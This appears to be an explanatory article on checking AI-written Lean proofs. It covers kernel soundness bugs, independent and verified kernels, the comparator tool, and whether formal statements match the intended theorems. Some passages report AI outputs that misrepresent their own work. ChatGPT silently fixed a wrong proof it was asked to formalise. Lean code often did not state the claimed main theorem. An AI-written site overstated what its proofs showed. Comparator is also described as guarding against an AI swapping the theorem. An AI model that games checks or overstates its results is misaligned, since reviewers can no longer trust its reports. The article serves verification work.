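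Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO search the official kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, and de Moura says nanoda caught all of them.

The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel. Five fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. One fixed a possible soundness bug, and the other six repaired lesser faults or added checks. Two of the five soundness bugs, the Collatz bug and one found in Selsam's search, could get a false proof past comparator if it ran without an external kernel such as nanoda. The Lean FRO has since made its online version of comparator run nanoda by default, and it tracks nanoda daily so that users get fixes quickly.

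Lean keeps each finished proof as an object that other programs can recheck, which uses a lot of memory. Lawrence Paulson (2026), the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned this approach in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on 30 July, two days after the Collatz fix. He compared it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel.

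Independent checkers do catch errors that a kernel misses. De Moura's March essay gave an example from 2022, and the August errors supply several more. The clearest is the bug from Selsam's search that could get past comparator, because the official kernel failed even under the recommended procedure but nanoda did not. However, the August examples came from a deliberate search for errors, not from a false theorem that somebody was relying on.

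Paulson's other argument, that Lean's kernel does too much, has held up better. Lean builds rules for inductive types, which define things like lists and trees, into its logic. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants start from a much smaller logic and derive such definitions from it. The code that derives them is outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. The Collatz error was in the official kernel's handling of inductive types, and Paulson says that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from similarly elaborate features. Nanoda's small size didn't prevent its mistake, so a kernel's line count is only a rough guide to how easy it is to get right.

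Paulson admits that deriving everything from a small logic is tedious, "like breaking rocks". He also says Isabelle has had soundness bugs and another could turn up tomorrow. Isabelle doesn't need to store proofs because its programming language allows only the kernel to create theorems. But this leaves an outsider who doubts the kernel with no finished proof to check with a different kernel.

The Lean developers have since moved somewhat closer to Paulson's position on complexity. Arthur Adjedj is renovating the kernel and writing simpler ones that people can check more easily against Lean's rules.

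### Kernels with their own correctness proofs

Lean 4.35.0, released on 12 October 2026, added the command "lake check", which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The command exports a project and rechecks it with a stripped-down version of the official kernel, inside a sandbox that restricts what the project's code can do to the computer. With the option "--paranoid", it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. Another copy of the official kernel stops with an error if it detects corrupted memory.

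Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner started on 30 July with a different idea, a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. Con-leche's proof is about the program itself, so it doesn't have to be repeated for every theorem. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

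The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, it works like this.

1. The model interprets each Lean statement as a set, and each proof of the statement as a member of that set.
2. False becomes the empty set.
3. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

Con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of False, provided that the program runs as written and the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption about consistency is unavoidable, because a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

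Relying on con-leche's proof is also somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked it. That kernel had just turned out to have several bugs, and an AI system wrote the proof. But a bug would undermine the result only if the proof depended on it, and other kernels can recheck the proof.

The proof also doesn't cover Lean's compiler or its runtime, the code that supports programs as they run. A bug in either could make con-leche behave differently from the program in the proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Rust's compiler or runtime has the same bug as Lean's. An attacker could still look for a different bug in each checker, as with the Collatz proof, but the bugs would have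 to be in the compilers or runtimes instead of the checking algorithm.

In November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and people rushed to check it with con-leche. By Breitner's count, the Kernel Arena now has 36 checkers. Carneiro's proof for lean4lean may be close to completion. On 3 December Breitner reported rumours that AI had finished the theoretical part, but nobody had published it. De Moura particularly wants this proof because lean4lean follows the official kernel's code closely.

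### Checking tens of millions of lines

These tools help only if somebody runs them, and AI is making that harder by producing very long proofs. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and is about 500,000 lines long. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at that code. In a 2026 post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, he writes that his own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Buzzard rejects both the view that a Lean check settles everything and the view that soundness bugs make it nearly worthless. He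 noted that many of the several hundred papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October had not yet been systematically put through the tests he recommends, although he had no reason to expect failures.

De Moura cites a formal proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem with more than 50 million lines, about twenty times the size of Mathlib, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. If con-leche kept up its Mathlib speed, it would need about half an hour for 50 million lines and 11 hours for a billion, so running time may not be the main obstacle. De Moura writes that the current method of exporting a whole project to an external kernel does not scale to this size. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on ways for external kernels to check only what has changed.

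## Whether the statement checked is the one that was meant

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the original problem or theorem. Kernels don't test for this because they process only the Lean version, so running more of them doesn't help if the statement is unfaithful.

Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes this:

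```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n > 2) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun hpq => absurd hpq.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The arrow means "if … then", but the author needed "and". The theorem therefore says that there are numbers p and q which, *if* they are both prime, add up to n. Taking p = q = 0 proves it, since 0 is not prime and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean is right to accept this proof, but the theorem is not Goldbach's conjecture, despite its name.

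Other mistakes make a statement false instead of too easy. In his November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean compiles the statement, but nobody can prove it. People tend to notice mistakes like this when the prover gets stuck or finds the counterexample. The mistake in the Goldbach example makes the statement easier to prove, so a proof can succeed without anyone noticing the mistake.

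AlphaProof's Olympiad result largely avoided mistranslation because experts translated the six questions into Lean by hand. In training, a loose translation only meant that AlphaProof practised on a slightly different problem. Mistranslation matters more in a research paper, because readers want to know about one particular theorem. It is also harder to rule out, because the theorem's definitions may be missing from Mathlib and the same AI system may have written both the formal statement and the proof.

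### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard suggests four questions for anyone told that a proof "is checked in Lean", particularly if AI wrote the code.

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? This catches mistakes like the arrow in the Goldbach example. Somebody who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.
2. Does the code compile? This catches code that is broken, incomplete or written for a different version of Lean. A computer can answer it, given enough memory.
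3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? An author can leave a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry", or add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step. Both compile. A Lean command that lists every axiom behind a theorem exposes both.
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Independent kernels can recheck the proof.

Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for rechecking doubtful proofs, automates much of this. A person puts the trusted statement in one file, and the AI system's proof goes in another. Comparator confirms that the two files use the same statement and definitions and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, then checks the proof with the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises using it on any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. Comparator stops an AI system from changing the theorem unnoticed,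 but a person still has to get the trusted file right.

De Moura raised the same worry in his interview with The Peterman Pod. He asked how anyone can know that an exported proof is about Fermat's Last Theorem and not "2 plus 3 equals 4". He answered that some independent kernels print the statement along with everything it depends on. That helps only if someone reads the printout, which can be very long.

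Buzzard says a Lean expert can usually compare the formal statement with the intended one easily, but he gives two hard cases. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The other case is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

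He adds that the strongest evidence that the theorem was stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a mistake in defining one sporadic group would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false. But the proof would not reveal a mistake that let too many groups onto the list, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

*The Footprint Moved* gives a small example of all four tests in use. It comes from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, which applied Buzzard's questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. But in at least thirteen places the site's text had overstated what the Lean files proved, which no kernel could have detected. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed other overstatements.

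### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Buzzard's main example is the collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. About 45 per cent came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems, or 13 per cent, doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, though Buzzard still considers that result impressive. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published while some of the formalisations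 were unfinished.

These are the easiest mismatches to find, because the main theorem is missing. For the other 250 or so, someone still has to check that the Lean version is faithful. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet run the four tests systematically. Three of them mostly need computing time. OpenAI keeps the code for the Lech paper in a folder of comparator challenges, so some of the preparation seems to be done. The remaining test, reading the statements, needs specialists in many fields and will probably take much longer.

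### The Navier–Stokes proof and the paper

Even if the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof may use a different argument from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In one, the AI system starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof, and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts some proof of the statement. In the other, it must translate a whole text, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing the meaning.

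They demonstrate the difference by giving ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. This is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests formalising a proof you are unsure about to see whether the argument breaks, and this doesn't work if an AI system repairs the argument along the way.

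Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof of September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up under an outside force. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean proof. One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operator N that differentiates a function in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the result of undoing N:

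- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ with m derivatives ≤ C · ‖F‖ with m + 4 derivatives;
- in Lean, ‖N⁻¹F‖ with m derivatives ≤ K · ‖F‖ with m + 5 derivatives.

The paper writes F as a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the waves' amplitudes shrink at least as fast as |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Undoing N loses one power of decay, and taking m derivatives loses another m, which leaves |k|⁻³. In two dimensions, those terms have a finite sum, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that leaves |k|⁻⁴ instead, so it needs a fifth derivative.

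The other difference is in a bound on a pressure term, one step towards showing that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds the term using only the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean proof also uses the gradient of that difference and reaches its bound by a different argument. Neither bound easily implies the other.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one and can't guarantee that the written one is correct. They are right, but this doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because both differences are in intermediate steps and the Lean proof reaches the final result from its own versions of those steps. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The practical risk is to people who reuse parts of the paper. Anyone who cites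 Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives is relying on a bound that OpenAI's Lean code does not prove.

The Spanish science blogger Francisco Villatoro (2026) replied in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* that the mismatch is unsurprising. He is sure that an AI system wrote the 166-page paper afterwards to explain the Lean proof, so people have to validate the Lean code rather than the paper. He read the paper twice and found its ideas convincing but the explanation incomplete in places.

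Villatoro goes too far when he says that a conceptual error in any of the 423,500 lines of Lean would destroy the whole proof. If an intermediate lemma isn't what its author intended but still leads to the final theorem, the theorem is proved. People have to check the final statement and the definitions it depends on, not all 94,719 declarations.

Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is similar in this respect. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of it with the published papers. The final statement correctly requires positive numbers, and the proof broadly follows the classical strategy. Many intermediate results differ from the published ones, but none of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error.

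### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but if no such n exists, r is undefined and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. Whether n exists depends on the polynomial, and deciding this in general is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. An unfaithful translation is easy to produce, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. r then equals 1, and Lean accepts the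 identity.

This rules out a perfect translator, human or machine, but it doesn't show how often translators make mistakes on ordinary papers, where authors normally prove that the things they define exist. A translator could also write "assuming that n exists" into the formal statement instead of trying to determine whether it does.

Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks into Lean is better evidence about current systems. In spring 2026 Meta announced a library of 45,000 verified Lean declarations. AI systems had done most of the checking that these matched the textbooks. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy went through them and found none that were accurate. In October Hales nevertheless listed the project among the milestones of autoformalisation.

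### De Moura on specifications

In software, there is often no written theorem to compare the formal statement with, so someone first has to decide what the program should do. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura predicts that specification will become "the core engineering discipline" as AI takes over the coding. He told The Peterman Pod that specifications are not always easy to write, and gave the example of Lean's simplifier, the tool that rewrites expressions into simpler forms. Users keep asking for changes to it, so it isn't clear what a full specification would be.

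De Moura's essay describes an AI system that rewrites the code for encrypting web traffic. The new code passes every test, but its running time depends slightly on the secret key, which could let an attacker work out the key. De Moura says a proof of constant running time would expose the flaw instantly, which is true only if somebody had thought to require one. The zlib theorem had the same kind of gap, since it didn't require compression to make files smaller.

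He also argues that trying to prove a specification exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof fails. That works for a specification that is too strong, but one that is too weak is easy to prove, as in the Goldbach example. In the process he describes, a designer states a property and the AI system turns it into a formal statement, which is the one part of the work that the kernel can't check.

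De Moura recognises that somebody has to decide what "correct" means. He writes that the specification of a voting system or a medical device "encodes values, not just logic". Making the specification formal and public lets critics point to the exact line they object to, which is an advantage over rules buried in code, but it doesn't settle disagreements about those values. Most people can't read Lean, so de Moura suggests that AI systems could explain specifications in plain language. But someone would have to check those explanations too, as Bastounis and colleagues point out about translating Lean proofs back into English.

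### Believing a proof without understanding it

De Moura wants machine checking to free mathematicians from taking results on faith or authority. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, doubts that it can. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

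Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. Lean automates the sceptic's part. But mathematicians sharpen their intuition by raising and answering objections themselves, and they don't get that practice if they only read that a check succeeded.

By Friedman's standard, mathematicians don't know many of the results they use, since few have studied the proof of every theorem they cite. A Lean check is also a better authority than an expert's reputation, because other people can repeat it. But it doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues wrote in October that mathematicians would like to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but also hope that a proof will contain ideas they can use elsewhere.

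Formalising a proof doesn't have to reduce understanding of it. In December 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he was unsure about. The resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished in July 2022. De Moura says the team didn't fully understand Scholze's proof when they formalised it, yet they simplified it. They worked by hand, with Lean showing them what remained to be proved at each step, and Scholze contributed as they went.
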